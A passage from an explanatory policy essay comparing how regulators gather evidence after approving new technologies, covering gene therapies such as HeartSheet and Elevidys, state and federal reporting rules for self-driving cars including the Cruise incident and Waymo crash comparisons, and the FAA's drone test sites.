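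With HeartSheet, statistical adjustment changed which group appeared to be doing better, so such comparisons need caution. Sarepta's results make a lasting benefit from Elevidys more plausible, and a large enough difference would be hard to dismiss. But the results are weaker evidence than a three-year randomized trial would have provided, and they came more than a year after the FDA widened the approval.

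### How much the expiry date explains

Japan's approvals expire and American ones do not, but this difference does not fully explain why Japan removed a failed product and the United States kept one. Marks signed a new and wider approval for Elevidys, and a Japanese minister who was equally convinced could have given HeartSheet full approval. The lack of an expiry date would have mattered if Marks had agreed with the reviewers, because Elevidys would then have kept its accelerated approval unless the FDA removed it through a separate process.

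Two other Sarepta drugs for Duchenne with accelerated approval, Amondys 45 and Vyondys 53, are a better test of the default. In 2025 Sarepta reported that their confirmatory trial had missed its primary endpoint after 96 weeks. The company said the pandemic had disrupted the trial, and that the drugs had a meaningful effect once it excluded the affected data. Excluding data after seeing the results gives a company many chances to find a favorable analysis, though the disruption may have been real. Both drugs stayed on the market, and by mid-2026 the FDA was considering Sarepta's request for full approval. In Japan, the company would have needed full approval to keep selling them past a set date.

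More people also depended on Elevidys than on HeartSheet. Elevidys brought in $131.5 million in the third quarter of 2025, after Sarepta had stopped supplying it to patients who could not walk. HeartSheet's transplants over eight years would have cost less than a twentieth of that at the listed price. Families of boys with Duchenne had few other options, and regulators in any country would probably have found Elevidys harder to remove than HeartSheet.

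Elevidys may eventually provide a fairer comparison, because Japanese and American regulators will have judged the same product under different defaults. Japan approved it conditionally in May 2025, so its supplier there will have to submit evidence before the approval expires.

### How often companies finish the required studies

Mooghali and colleagues checked on the studies required for 52 accelerated approvals that the FDA granted between 2013 and 2023. All 52 were for "breakthrough therapies", a label the FDA gives to drugs that look much better than existing treatments in early trials. In January 2024 the studies stood as follows:

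| Status | Number of approvals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled: the FDA accepted the final report | 26 | 50% |
| Submitted: the FDA had the final report | 1 | 2% |
| Ongoing and on schedule | 7 | 13% |
| Delayed | 5 | 10% |
| Not started | 7 | 13% |
| Released: the FDA no longer required the study | 6 | 12% |

Half of the fulfilled requirements took more than 27.6 months after approval to complete. The figures do not show how many of those studies met their original deadlines, so the share that finished on time is below half. Most of the studies that had not started were tied to recent approvals, whose median age was about 13 months. The six released requirements are more worrying because the FDA had concluded that those studies were no longer feasible or would not produce useful data.

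These figures may not apply to gene therapies for rare diseases, since 49 of the 52 approvals were for cancers and blood disorders. Studies of rare diseases can take longer because there are fewer patients to recruit.

Many drugs are approved on surrogate endpoints without any requirement for a confirmatory study. Among breakthrough therapies that received ordinary approval, Mooghali and colleagues found 61 whose main trials had relied only on surrogates. The FDA required a study to confirm effectiveness for just four. It accepts some surrogates as well established, so not all of the others needed one. But the researchers found ten cases in which the surrogate was not on the FDA's published list for any disease.

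#### What the studies have to show

A company can complete a study that could never have produced a clear negative answer. In *Addressing Efficacy Uncertainties in Expedited Programs for Gene Therapy Products*, Nakamura, Takashima and colleagues (2026) looked at what regulators asked for after approving 18 gene therapies early. Eight had accelerated approval in the United States and eleven had conditional authorization in Europe, with one product in both groups.

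Six of the eight American approvals relied on surrogate endpoints or tumor responses. Seven of the eleven European ones relied on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as how often people with hemophilia bled or whether babies with a muscle disease survived. European regulators mostly wanted to know whether a benefit would last, while the FDA more often needed to know whether there was one. This difference does not show that Europe has higher standards, because five of the eight American approvals were for cancer, compared with four of the eleven European ones.

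According to the researchers' descriptions, regulators required a randomized comparison for only three of the eight American approvals and three of the eleven European ones. Many of the other required studies followed the original patients for longer or collected data on new ones. For Tecelra, a treatment for a rare cancer, the FDA asked for a trial's final report, with a more precise estimate of how often tumors shrank and how long the responses lasted.

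Studies without a comparison group can be informative. Tumors rarely shrink without treatment, and if a hemophilia patient starts bleeding again, the treatment has probably worn off. But these studies are much less useful for a disease like Duchenne, in which children decline at different rates and some are still improving when they are treated. A regulator who wants the result to affect the approval has to require a study that could show the product does not work.

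Three of the eleven European products later moved to standard authorization, and companies withdrew three others. Nakamura and colleagues do not say why the companies withdrew them. Gene therapies can be very expensive, and companies sometimes leave a market because they cannot agree on a price, so the withdrawals alone are not evidence that the yearly renewals worked.

### Who held the patient data

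The makers ran the main studies in both countries and held most of the data. Terumo collected the records of both the HeartSheet patients and the comparison group, and Japanese inspectors checked its documents. Sarepta ran EMBARK and chose the outside comparison group for its three-year results.

Outsiders could learn much more about HeartSheet's failure than about Sarepta's later claims of success. The Japanese reviewers published the assumptions behind the study, the results before and after weighting, and Terumo's arguments along with their own replies. Sarepta announced its three-year findings itself and promised to present the full data later. The FDA's reviewers had seen the detailed results of EMBARK, but their view did not prevail once Marks disagreed.

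European regulators sometimes require companies to use registries, which collect records of patients treated in ordinary practice. Hospitals or medical societies often run the registries, so the company may not be the only one with the data. For Tecartus, the one product in both of Nakamura's groups, the EMA required registry-based studies, while the FDA asked for another group of patients in a trial. Incident reports also give the FDA some information that does not come through the company.

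Japan's requirement to follow every patient also lets regulators calculate the rate of harm, because they know how many people received the product as well as how many were harmed. Following everyone is practical when a treatment involves surgery at a few hospitals and costs $99,000. For Elevidys, the public estimate of how many people had been treated came from Sarepta.

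## What can the study see? Self-driving cars

Japan's regulators could compare HeartSheet patients with other patients because they had required the manufacturer to follow every person treated. Florida asked for nothing similar from companies testing self-driving cars. When the state's motor vehicle department had to report to the legislature in 2014, it had no mileage reports to use, and companies had done very little testing in the state.

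### Reports on cars that had barely arrived

Florida Trend's *Snapshot* described most of the state's activity in 2013 as "on paper, not pavement" and noted that Google was not testing cars there. Audi planned a demonstration drive for the governor on a Tampa expressway in July 2014, according to Automotive Fleet (2014). The report had been finished five months earlier.

The department filed its report on 10 February 2014, two days early. According to Dahdah, the department worked from other governments' documents. It compared Florida's law with eight recommendations that the vehicle safety regulator NHTSA had made to the states, and found that Florida met four. It also looked at the rules in California, Nevada and Michigan. Nevada put red license plates on test cars so that other drivers could recognize them, but the department doubted this would work in Florida, which already had more than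 200 specialty plates. The department proposed no change to the law, writing that there were "many unknowns" and that policymaking was "difficult, at best".

The department may well have been right that detailed safety rules were premature. But NHTSA's eight recommendations included requiring reports on how the cars performed in testing. Florida could have adopted that requirement without knowing anything about the cars, and the reports would have provided data for the next study.

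Dahdah also thinks the report helped bring in money, because Tampa's expressway authority was able to accept a federal contract for a pilot program once the report was done. The 2012 act, as passed by the Florida House of Representatives, does not require the report to be finished first, so the timing may be a coincidence.

The legislature widened the permission three times. In 2014 it let research organizations linked to accredited educational institutions test the cars (Justia, *2014 Florida Statutes*, 2014). In 2016 it removed the testing rules altogether. The department had read the 2012 law more narrowly than its wording, letting only test drivers designated by a manufacturer use autonomous mode and allowing empty cars only on closed courses. The 2016 law ended both limits, along with the $5 million insurance requirement for testers, according to a Florida Senate bill analysis. In 2019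 legislators stopped requiring a driver's license in fully autonomous cars. The House vote was 110–0 (Florida House of Representatives, *House of Representatives Staff Analysis*, 2019).

The 2016 law let cars drive with nobody inside, but it was more careful about truck platooning, in which trucks follow each other closely and brake together by radio link while drivers still steer. Florida's transportation department had to study platooning before it could run a pilot, and had to report the results to the governor and legislature. The manufacturers needed $5 million of insurance.

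Michigan's testing law gave industry a formal part in the state's study (Michigan Legislature, 2013). It required the state transportation department to consult the secretary of state and experts from carmakers and automation companies, then report by February 2016 on what else "continued safe testing" might require. *Automated Vehicle Industry Activities in Michigan* (Michigan Department of Transportation and Center for Automotive Research, 2017) reports that industry had also helped shape the law.

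Unlike Florida, Michigan had a ban on operating automated vehicles to fall back on. Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Vehicle Code* shows that lawmakers repealed the ban in December 2016, ten months after the report was due. Justia's *2019 Michigan Compiled Laws* (2019) shows that the state also created a Council on Future Mobility to make recommendations. The timing is consistent with the legislature waiting for the study and then acting on it, but the legislature had asked how to keep testing safe and then permitted ordinary use.

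New York set its permission for testing to expire before the official evaluation was due. Its 2017 law let companies test self-driving cars with state approval until 1 April 2018. Companies had to report on their tests by 1 March, according to Route Fifty's *New York State Gives Official Green Light for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2017), while the motor vehicle department and State Police had until 1 June. The Alternative Fuels Data Center, a federal information service, records that legislators amended the law on 12 April and asked for another report by June 2019. Testing could continue, and legislators made that decision with, at most, the companies' accounts of their own tests.

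Several states ordered a study before they legislated. Nowakowski and Henneman (2019), in *Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, surveyed them for Montana's legislators:

- North Dakota told its transportation department in 2017 to study the cars in collaboration with the industry, and passed rules for their operation in 2019.
- Utah ordered a study of best practices in 2016 and passed an operating law in 2019.
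- Idaho's governor set up a committee in 2018, which encouraged the legislature to allow testing and deployment.
- Washington set up a work group in 2018 that was expected to continue through 2023. A 2021 law carried out one of its recommendations by adding a definition of "autonomous".

These studies were mostly about which laws to change. That is a sensible question before any self-driving cars arrive, and lawyers and officials can answer it without finding out how often the cars crash.

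### Texas studies a program three months old

Texas had allowed driverless cars since 2017 without requiring a state permit. Under SB 2807, enacted in June 2025, companies running driverless commercial services need authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles, which can revoke it. The Department of Public Safety collects the companies' plans for dealing with police and firefighters. The rules became enforceable on 28 May 2026.

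Texas's legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, and its committees study assigned subjects in between. For 2026, the Senate transportation committee's assignment was to "[s]tudy the deployment of autonomous vehicle technology" that SB 2807 had authorized. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, sent the committee a comment in August, reproduced in *Texas should collect more data before evaluating its autonomous vehicle program* (2026). The think tank argued that three months was too short to evaluate the program, and that the committee should focus on ensuring the state collected good data for later.

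That is a fair point about the permit system. But driverless cars had been on Texas roads for years before the permits, and by mid-2026 companies had reported 237 crashes there to the federal government. If the state had also collected mileage since 2017, the committee could have calculated a crash rate and checked whether it was falling.

The foundation thought the most useful evidence would come from the motor vehicle department's reviews of complaints that a car had caused, or was likely to cause, death or serious injury. These reviews could identify a dangerous company quickly. They are much less suited to judging the whole program, because people complain only about harm they notice and blame on the car, and the complaints don't show how many miles the cars have driven.

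### Why disengagements measure safety badly

California has collected more data than most states. It legalized testing in 2012, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued rules for tests with a driver in 2014 and without one in 2018. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes what the companies had to report.

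Each company testing cars had to tell the DMV once a year how many miles its cars had driven in autonomous mode, how often the system had failed or a person had taken over for safety, and why. Dividing the miles by these disengagements gives a figure that can be mistaken for a safety score.

Suppose one company tests on quiet suburban streets and tells its drivers to take over only when a crash looks imminent. It records one disengagement every 20,000 miles. Another tests downtown, tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, and records one every 1,000 miles. The first company's score is 20 times better, though its cars may be worse and its testing is probably more dangerous. It could improve its score further by telling its drivers to wait even longer before taking over.

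The reports also left out the most important cars, those with the deployment permit that a company needs to charge passengers. They covered only vehicles with testing permits. Test cars in California drove a total of about 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. Waymo's deployed cars drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and September 2025, and no disengagement reports covered those miles. The DMV also required crash reports only for test vehicles, though it kept receiving them for deployed ones.

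In April 2026 the DMV abolished disengagement reports. Companies must now report:

- **Total miles driven**, for both test and deployed vehicles.
- **Immobilizations**, when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive it away or retrieve it. The company must give the length of the stop and state whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks.
- **System failures** that prevent the car from reliably doing its share of the driving.
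- **Hard braking**, for test vehicles only. The car must have slowed by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph), braking at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more.

Hard braking matters because 58% of the crashes that companies reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. If a car brakes for no good reason and someone hits it from behind, the other driver may get the blame, and a study that counted only at-fault crashes would miss the problem. NHTSA investigated the robotaxi company Cruise over this behavior and closed the case in 2024 after a software recall. It is therefore odd to exempt deployed cars, since they drive most of the miles.

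The rule on immobilizations covers stalled cars, which the DMV had been learning about from news reports and social media. In January 2023 San Francisco's transportation authority used emergency calls to show that stalled driverless cars were blocking traffic, sometimes for hours. It thought the calls captured only a fraction of the incidents, since most of those reported happened late at night, when few people were around to notice. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out the city's traffic signals and left Waymo cars stopped in the road. Companies must now report when several of their cars stall at once, a shared failure that may not show up in a record of individual crashes.

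Before testing an ordinary car without a driver, a company must also complete 50,000 miles with a driver. That distance is even less informative than the 250,000 test miles in the Washington, D.C., bill. By RAND's figures, a car with ten times the human rate of reported crashes would still have a 39% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a reported crash. The requirement can stop a company whose car is obviously unready, but most of the evidence about safety will have to come from later driving.

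### Crashes without miles

The main source of national data is Standing General Order 2021-01, which NHTSA issued in June 2021. It requires manufacturers, software developers and fleet operators that NHTSA names to report certain crashes in which an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. It covers both driverless systems and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which need a person to pay attention.

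At first, companies had one day to report a crash if it killed someone, sent someone to the hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an air bag, or left a vehicle needing a tow. For driverless systems, they also had to report minor crashes monthly if there was any property damage. NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes and don't have to report minor ones with damage of $1,000 or less. For driver-assistance systems, a tow alone no longer requires a report.

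The changes save companies some paperwork on minor crashes but make trends harder to follow. If reported minor crashes fell after June 2025, the cars might have improved, or companies might just have stopped reporting small damage such as broken mirrors.

Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three parts of a crash report as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was operating within the conditions its makers designed it for, and the written account of what happened. NHTSA still sees all three, but an outside researcher may learn that a car hit a cyclist without learning how it happened or whether a later software update fixed the fault.

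A bigger problem is that the order does not require companies to report miles. The Assembly committee's paper gives the federal figures as of June 2026. Companies had reported 927 crashes in the previous 12 months. Since 2021 they had reported 218 crashes with injuries, of which 183 were minor and seven serious, as well as two deaths. California had 1,352 crashes, Arizona 435 and Texas 237, and the committee's staff inferred from these counts that the cars operate mainly in those three states. That is a reasonable inference, but the federal data are of little use for measuring risk, because that requires knowing how much the cars drove as well as how often they crashed.

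A fair comparison with human drivers has to match the severity of the crashes as well as the distance driven, so California's mileage figures are not enough. At RAND's national rate, human drivers would have about 117 reported crashes over the 61.5 million miles that Waymo's deployed cars drove in the state. That number can't be compared directly with the 1,352 driverless crashes, which include other companies' cars and earlier years. Many of them were also bumps too slight for a human driver to report to the police.

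### Cruise

Cruise was a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, let it run a commercial service around the clock. Within days its cars had blocked emergency responders, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire truck. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could suspend or revoke Cruise's permits but had no formal power to take milder action, so it got Cruise to agree to halve its fleet.

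On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. An engineering review that Cruise commissioned found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over.

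Cruise staff met officials the next day. According to the DMV, the video they showed ended when the car first stopped, and the department did not receive the full recording until 13 October. Cruise replied that it had played the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise to investigate the matter later concluded that staff had meant to play all of it, but a bad internet connection had interfered in some of the meetings. Staff never told the officials about the dragging, although many people at the company knew of it by then. Cruise also left it out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

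On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver. Its two main grounds were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Two days later Cruise paused its driverless cars across the country.

In 2024, Cruise paid $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission for withholding information. It also paid NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports and agreed to closer supervision. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and paid another $500,000 under an agreement that let it avoid trial if it complied. The total of about $2.1 million was small for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. It never regained permission to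 operate cars in California without a person at the wheel. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024 and now uses the technology in its driver-assistance system.

The DMV suspended Cruise because of one crash and what the company had failed to disclose about it. No mandated study played a part. The only other company the DMV had acted against by mid-2026 was Pony.ai, which lost its permit after small rounding errors shut down a test car's software and the car hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021. That case also began with a crash report. In more than a decade of collecting disengagement reports, the DMV never took away a permit because of one.

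The case partly supports the argument that governments can correct mistakes without a study. The dragging was visible on video and took place in a city full of witnesses, yet the authorities still had to rely on the company to tell them about it. Two legal duties made the correction possible. Cruise needed a permit, so the DMV could stop its cars at once. Florida could not have acted that quickly by repealing its 2012 law. The federal order also required Cruise to file a report, so leaving out the dragging was itself an offense.

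San Francisco's evidence from emergency calls had less immediate effect. The Public Utilities Commission let the services expand seven months after the city presented that evidence. But complaints from the city's public safety officials led to a 2024 state law that requires companies to provide an emergency phone line and lets responders order cars out of an area. The DMV's 2026 rules also gave it formal powers like the one it had improvised with Cruise, so it can now cut a company's fleet, hours or territory, or require a person in the car again. The law and the rules added conditions in response to complaints and a scandal.

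### How Waymo compares with human drivers

The strongest evidence that driverless cars can be safer than people comes from Waymo. In 2025 a team of its researchers led by Kristofer Kusano published a comparison in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covering 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January of that year. They went about it as follows:

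1. They took Waymo's crashes from its reports under the federal order and sorted them by severity, to avoid comparing scrapes with injuries.
2. They divided each count by Waymo's own record of its driverless mileage.
3. They estimated the human rate from police crash records and traffic volumes in the same areas. They left out freeways, where Waymo was not yet carrying the public, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drove most.
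4. They raised the human figure for injury crashes, because people do not report all of them to the police.

Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. They had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or death, but there were so few of these that the true reduction could have been anywhere from 39% to 99%. On its website, Waymo later reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries and about 80% fewer with any injury, over 127 million miles up to September 2025.

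The adjustment for unreported crashes is the easiest part to dispute, since it relies on a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. But the conclusion would hold even if police heard about every injury crash. The human rate would then be 68% of the figure Waymo used. A car with 20% of the adjusted rate would have 0.20 / 0.68, or 29%, of the unadjusted rate, so the reduction would shrink from 80% to 71%.

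In 2024, researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used insurance claims instead of police reports to study 25.3 million driverless miles. Human drivers would be expected to generate 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims over that distance, while Waymo's cars had nine and two. Claims can take years to settle, and both injury claims were still open, but an insurer has its own reasons to want accurate figures.

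The more serious objections are about what the numbers cover. The average human driver includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars without modern safety features. Beating that average is worthwhile, but a robotaxi often replaces a sober professional in a fairly new car, which is a harder standard to beat. Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who warned with Widen about clusters of crashes from a single bad update, has also argued that Waymo's mileage is too small to settle whether its cars kill fewer people. The 56.7 million miles in the published study are about a fifth of RAND's 275-million-mile minimum. The results also cover only Waymo, so they may not apply to other companies such as Cruise, which had a permit for the same service in the same city.

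The 2025 study was written entirely by Waymo employees, and no law required it. Reviewers and readers can check the crashes against federal records, but they have to trust Waymo for most of the mileage. A company with bad results could have withheld its mileage, so the public is likely to see comparisons only from companies with good results. I still put considerable weight on the findings, because the differences are too large for any of the known weaknesses to explain.

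### Federal bills in 2026

Congress has considered replacing this patchwork since 2017. The latest attempt is the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, the third bill of that name, which Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced on 5 February (text in Bill Sponsor, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, 2026). Five days later a House panel approved it by 12 votes to 11 (Briceno, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, 2026). The bill would set national safety standards, override state laws on self-driving cars and allow cars without steering wheels (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026).

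The bill would require each manufacturer to write a safety case, a documented argument that its vehicle is safe enough to use. It would also create a national repository for crash and mileage data, according to PolicySoup's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). If companies reported the two in matching categories, anyone with access could calculate a crash rate for every company, including those that now publish nothing.

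At a hearing on a draft, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, objected that companies would not have to routinely submit their safety cases to NHTSA or the Department of Transportation. If a company keeps its safety case in its own files, the document is useful mainly after something has gone wrong, when an investigator can ask for it. Smart Cities Dive also quotes Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, who wanted more data on unexpected stops and how they affect first responders.

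The repository would replace NHTSA's 2021 order. State and local transportation agencies could use it, including its national mileage figures, but Sidley Austin's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* explains that these agencies could no longer require crash reports that the repository already covers. California's 2026 rules keep crash reporting in force even if the federal government drops its own requirement, and the bill would put that backup at risk.

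In June, Congress Docket's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) still listed the February vote as the bill's last action. A separate highway bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, had more support. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that a House committee approved it 62 to 2 on 22 May. It would create the first federal framework for driverless commercial trucks. Sidley Austin's *The BUILD America 250 Act* (2026) says it was meant to replace a highway law that expires on 30 September 2026. Sidley Austin's earlier article on the SELF DRIVE Act suggested that Congress could fold that bill into the highway legislation. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again. Until one passes, companies must report their crashes to NHTSA, but outside states such as California they can decide whether to publish how many miles their cars drive.

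## What is the study asked to find out? Drones

Officials who had to report on self-driving cars often did not know how far the cars had driven. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, was better placed to study drones, because commercial operators needed its permission to fly and its test sites recorded nearly 15,000 flights in under four years. But Congress had ordered the testing mainly to help the FAA let more drones fly.

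### The 2012 act

The FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012 required a plan to "safely accelerate" the integration of civilian drones into US airspace. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2012) reported, while the bill awaited final passage, that the plan had to achieve full integration as soon as practicable and by 30 September 2015 at the latest. For the FAA, full integration means that drones fly routinely among other aircraft without needing approval for each flight. Congress had barred the FAA from writing most rules to protect space tourism passengers, but it ordered the agency to write rules for drones and decided in advance that those rules should allow more flying.

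The act also set up a program at six test ranges. In the conference text, the U.S. Congress (2012) required the program to provide for "verification of the safety" of drones before integration, so a serious danger discovered in testing might have delayed it. But the FAA had to issue a general rule allowing small drones to fly by August 2014, while its final report to Congress on the test projects was not due until 2017. Under another section, the agency had to determine whether some drones could fly safely before it had finished its plan and rules.

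The FAA missed most of its deadlines. In *FAA's Progress and Challenges in Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Hampton (2014) testified for the Transportation Department's inspector general that the FAA had completed nine of the act's 17 drone provisions, most of them late. The dates below come from that testimony and from *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

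| Step | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Choose six test sites | August 2012 | December 2013 |
| Have one test project running | February 2013 | April 2014 |
| Issue a general rule for small drones | August 2014 | June 2016 |
| Integrate drones into US airspace | September 2015 | Still incomplete in 2026 |
| Report to Congress on the test projects | May 2017 | Postponed to December 2023 or later |

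### Commercial flights before the general rule

The act let the FAA exempt some drones from the airworthiness certificate, the official approval that an aircraft is fit to fly. The agency had to consider each drone's size, weight, speed and capabilities, whether it would stay within the operator's sight, and how close it would come to airports and populated areas. The first exemptions went to film and television companies in September 2014. By early December the FAA had received 159 requests and approved seven.

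Approvals then came much faster. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* reports that the FAA had granted 548 exemptions by June 2015, for uses such as photographing property, inspecting power lines and surveying crops. In March 2015 the FAA also began giving exempted companies a blanket permit to fly small drones up to 200 feet, by day, within sight and away from airports.

Five of the six test sites had made a total of only about 195 flights by March 2015, and the FAA said it was too early to assess their results. Hundreds of companies therefore got permission before the agency could learn much from the test program. But the FAA had started with flights in which a mistake would probably do little harm. It did not need a national research program to decide that a film crew could fly a light camera drone over its own set.

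Others found the FAA too slow. Test site operators said approval to use the airspace could take 90 days or longer. One site had a location in Iceland, where approval could take as few as ten days, and Amazon was testing in Canada. Australia had had drone regulations since 2002, and Japan had allowed farmers to use drones since the 1980s.

The general rule, known as Part 107, took effect in August 2016. It let anyone with a remote pilot certificate fly a drone weighing less than 55 pounds in certain airspace without individual approval, if they flew by day, below 400 feet, within sight and not over people. Operators could apply for a waiver to fly outside these limits. The FAA later let pilots fly at night without a waiver if they had up-to-date training or testing and their drones carried anti-collision lights visible for three miles, as GAO noted in 2023.

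### Who chose the research at the test sites

Universities and state bodies ran the test sites, and a seventh site joined in 2016. The FAA did not fund their general operations, so they relied on paying users, state money, research grants and investment. The agency said it therefore could not tell them what to research. It also could not demand particular research results, beyond the operating and safety data their flight permits required. Officials thought directing the work without paying for it might break the Antideficiency Act, a law that stops agencies from accepting most voluntary services.

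In June 2014 the inspector general's office recommended that the FAA determine what data it needed from the sites. That October the FAA gave the sites a list of possible research topics, but three sites told GAO that the list was too broad to guide them. Four years later, the National Academies found that the FAA still had not determined which test data could inform its risk assessments.

Companies still did plenty of relevant research at the sites. In Texas, users tested whether search-and-rescue drones could detect an "intruder" aircraft and warn other drones to take evasive action. In New York, a company tested ways to protect a drone's radio link from hackers. An insurance company worked with the Virginia site for over a year on a safety case for inspecting damaged houses with drones, including dozens of experiments on hazards such as a drone losing power above a roof. In November 2018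 the FAA let the company fly drones over people and beyond the operator's sight, but only in sparsely populated communities.

The insurance company's case is a good example of research informing what the FAA permits. The company had to show how it would control particular dangers, and the FAA limited where it could fly. But a company that pays for research chooses questions whose answers will help it get approved. It has little reason to pay for a study of whether the FAA should restrict drones that are already flying.

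### What happened to the test data

The sites recorded 14,917 flights between April 2015 and December 2018. Annual flights peaked at 6,008 in 2016 and fell to 2,788 in 2018, partly because the general rule let companies test small drones without a special permit. The FAA asked the sites to log flights made under that rule but did not require it. The wider permission therefore reduced the data from the program meant to study drones, though site staff said the remaining tests were more complex.

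For each flight, the FAA's database held details such as its length, whether the drone had flown beyond the operator's sight, and any accident. It also had data on lost control links. Officials told GAO that they could in theory combine these records to find out which models or conditions carried a greater risk of a crash. They had intended to analyze trends by September 2016, but three years later they still had no plan for doing so. The agency had directly used data from the sites in only "a few cases".

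Even a thorough analysis could not have shown that collisions would be rare enough. Suppose that none of the flights ended in a collision with another aircraft. By the formula that RAND used for self-driving cars, the FAA could then say with 95% confidence only that the collision rate was below:

2.996 / 14,917 ≈ 0.0002, or about 1 in 5,000 flights

According to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), the FAA forecast more than a million commercial drones in the country by the end of 2025. If each flew once a day, one collision per 5,000 flights would mean about 200 collisions a day. The sites were much better suited to testing whether a sensor works, or what a drone does when it loses its radio link.

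The program's clearest effect was to loosen permits for other operators. The FAA had given the sites a blanket permit to fly small drones across most of the country. After seeing that the sites operated with acceptable safety, it gave other operators more flexible permits, such as ones covering larger areas.

The FAA may have tightened one requirement because of a test-site project. ASSURE, an alliance of universities that does research for the FAA, ran the project, and the agency used the data to develop a noise certification standard. A noise standard gives manufacturers a limit to meet, so this is the best example from the test sites of research adding a condition. But a standard can also make certification easier, because manufacturers know what they have to achieve. The data did not come from the FAA's flight database.

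Congress extended the test program in 2016 and 2018, which postponed the final report, but no permission depended on the report's delivery. Without another extension, the report would have been due by the end of 2023, more than seven years after the general rule took effect.

In response to GAO's auditors, the FAA wrote an analysis plan in September 2020 and put more about the program on its website, and GAO closed both of its recommendations. One question in the plan was whether findings from the test data would support further steps to enable complex flights. An analyst could fully answer this reasonable question without considering whether any existing flights should stop. In January 2026, General Aviation News reported that the FAA was expanding the network of sites for the first time since 2016, again to accelerate integration.

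### The Integration Pilot Program and BEYOND

The government's next program, the Integration Pilot Program, involved the communities under the flight paths. It ran from 2017 to 2020, according to FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. In May 2018 the Transportation Department chose ten teams, in which state, local or tribal governments worked with companies. Three of the test sites took part. The Alaska team, for instance, worked on inspecting pipelines in harsh weather.

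The program had a broader purpose than the test sites. It was meant to assess whether communities accepted low-altitude drones and to balance local interests against national ones. Residents could tell officials whether delivery drones bothered them, which collision tests would not reveal. But the program was also meant to speed up approval of flights that needed case-by-case permission. If a team found that residents disliked the drones, the FAA might choose different routes or quieter models, or decide that the company needed to explain itself better. The program's stated aims did not settle which it should do.

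Its successor, BEYOND, ended its first phase in 2025 after identifying more challenges, according to *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026). The FAA responded with a second phase, which will examine drones at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders. *FAA Launches BEYOND Phase 2 to Expand Drone Integration* (AirPro News, 2026) reports that the agency announced this phase on 27 August and will add up to eight participants. By then, the final rule on flights beyond the operator's sight had been under White House review for seven weeks, so any findings from the new phase can only inform later changes to the rule.

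### The National Academies' criticism

In 2016 Congress ordered an outside study of how the FAA judged the risks of drones. According to the National Academies' *Assessing the Risks of Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018), the study's task was to examine how the FAA might use probabilistic risk assessment "to streamline the integration" of drones.

In a probabilistic assessment, analysts estimate both how likely each accident is and how bad it would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone inspecting roofs falls once in 100,000 flights, and that one fall in 1,000 seriously injures someone. The risk is then one serious injury in 100 million flights. If an inspector on a ladder has a serious fall once in 100,000 climbs, the drone is 1,000 times safer. A regulator who considers only whether a falling drone could injure someone might forbid the safer method.

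The committee thought the FAA often made this kind of mistake. Dooley (2018), in *Federal Aviation Administration drone rules 'overly strict,' new report says*, quotes its view that the agency had a "near-zero tolerance for risk" and tended to overestimate the likelihood and severity of accidents. Meanwhile, drones could carry defibrillators to people in cardiac distress. Werfelman (2018), in *‘Overly Conservative’*, quotes the committee as attributing the FAA's caution to a "fear of making a mistake". The FAA had sponsored the study, so the criticism also suggests that the committee was independent of the agency.

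This supports the argument that waiting causes harm that regulators overlook. An official who approves a drone that kills someone will be held responsible, but nobody can identify the patient who would have lived if a defibrillator had arrived sooner by drone.

Some comparisons with other kinds of flying are harder to apply to drones. The National Academies noted that the public accepts more risk for people in private aircraft, probably because most people never fly in them. A drone has nobody on board, so the people at risk are those below it and in other aircraft, who may not have chosen to be near it.

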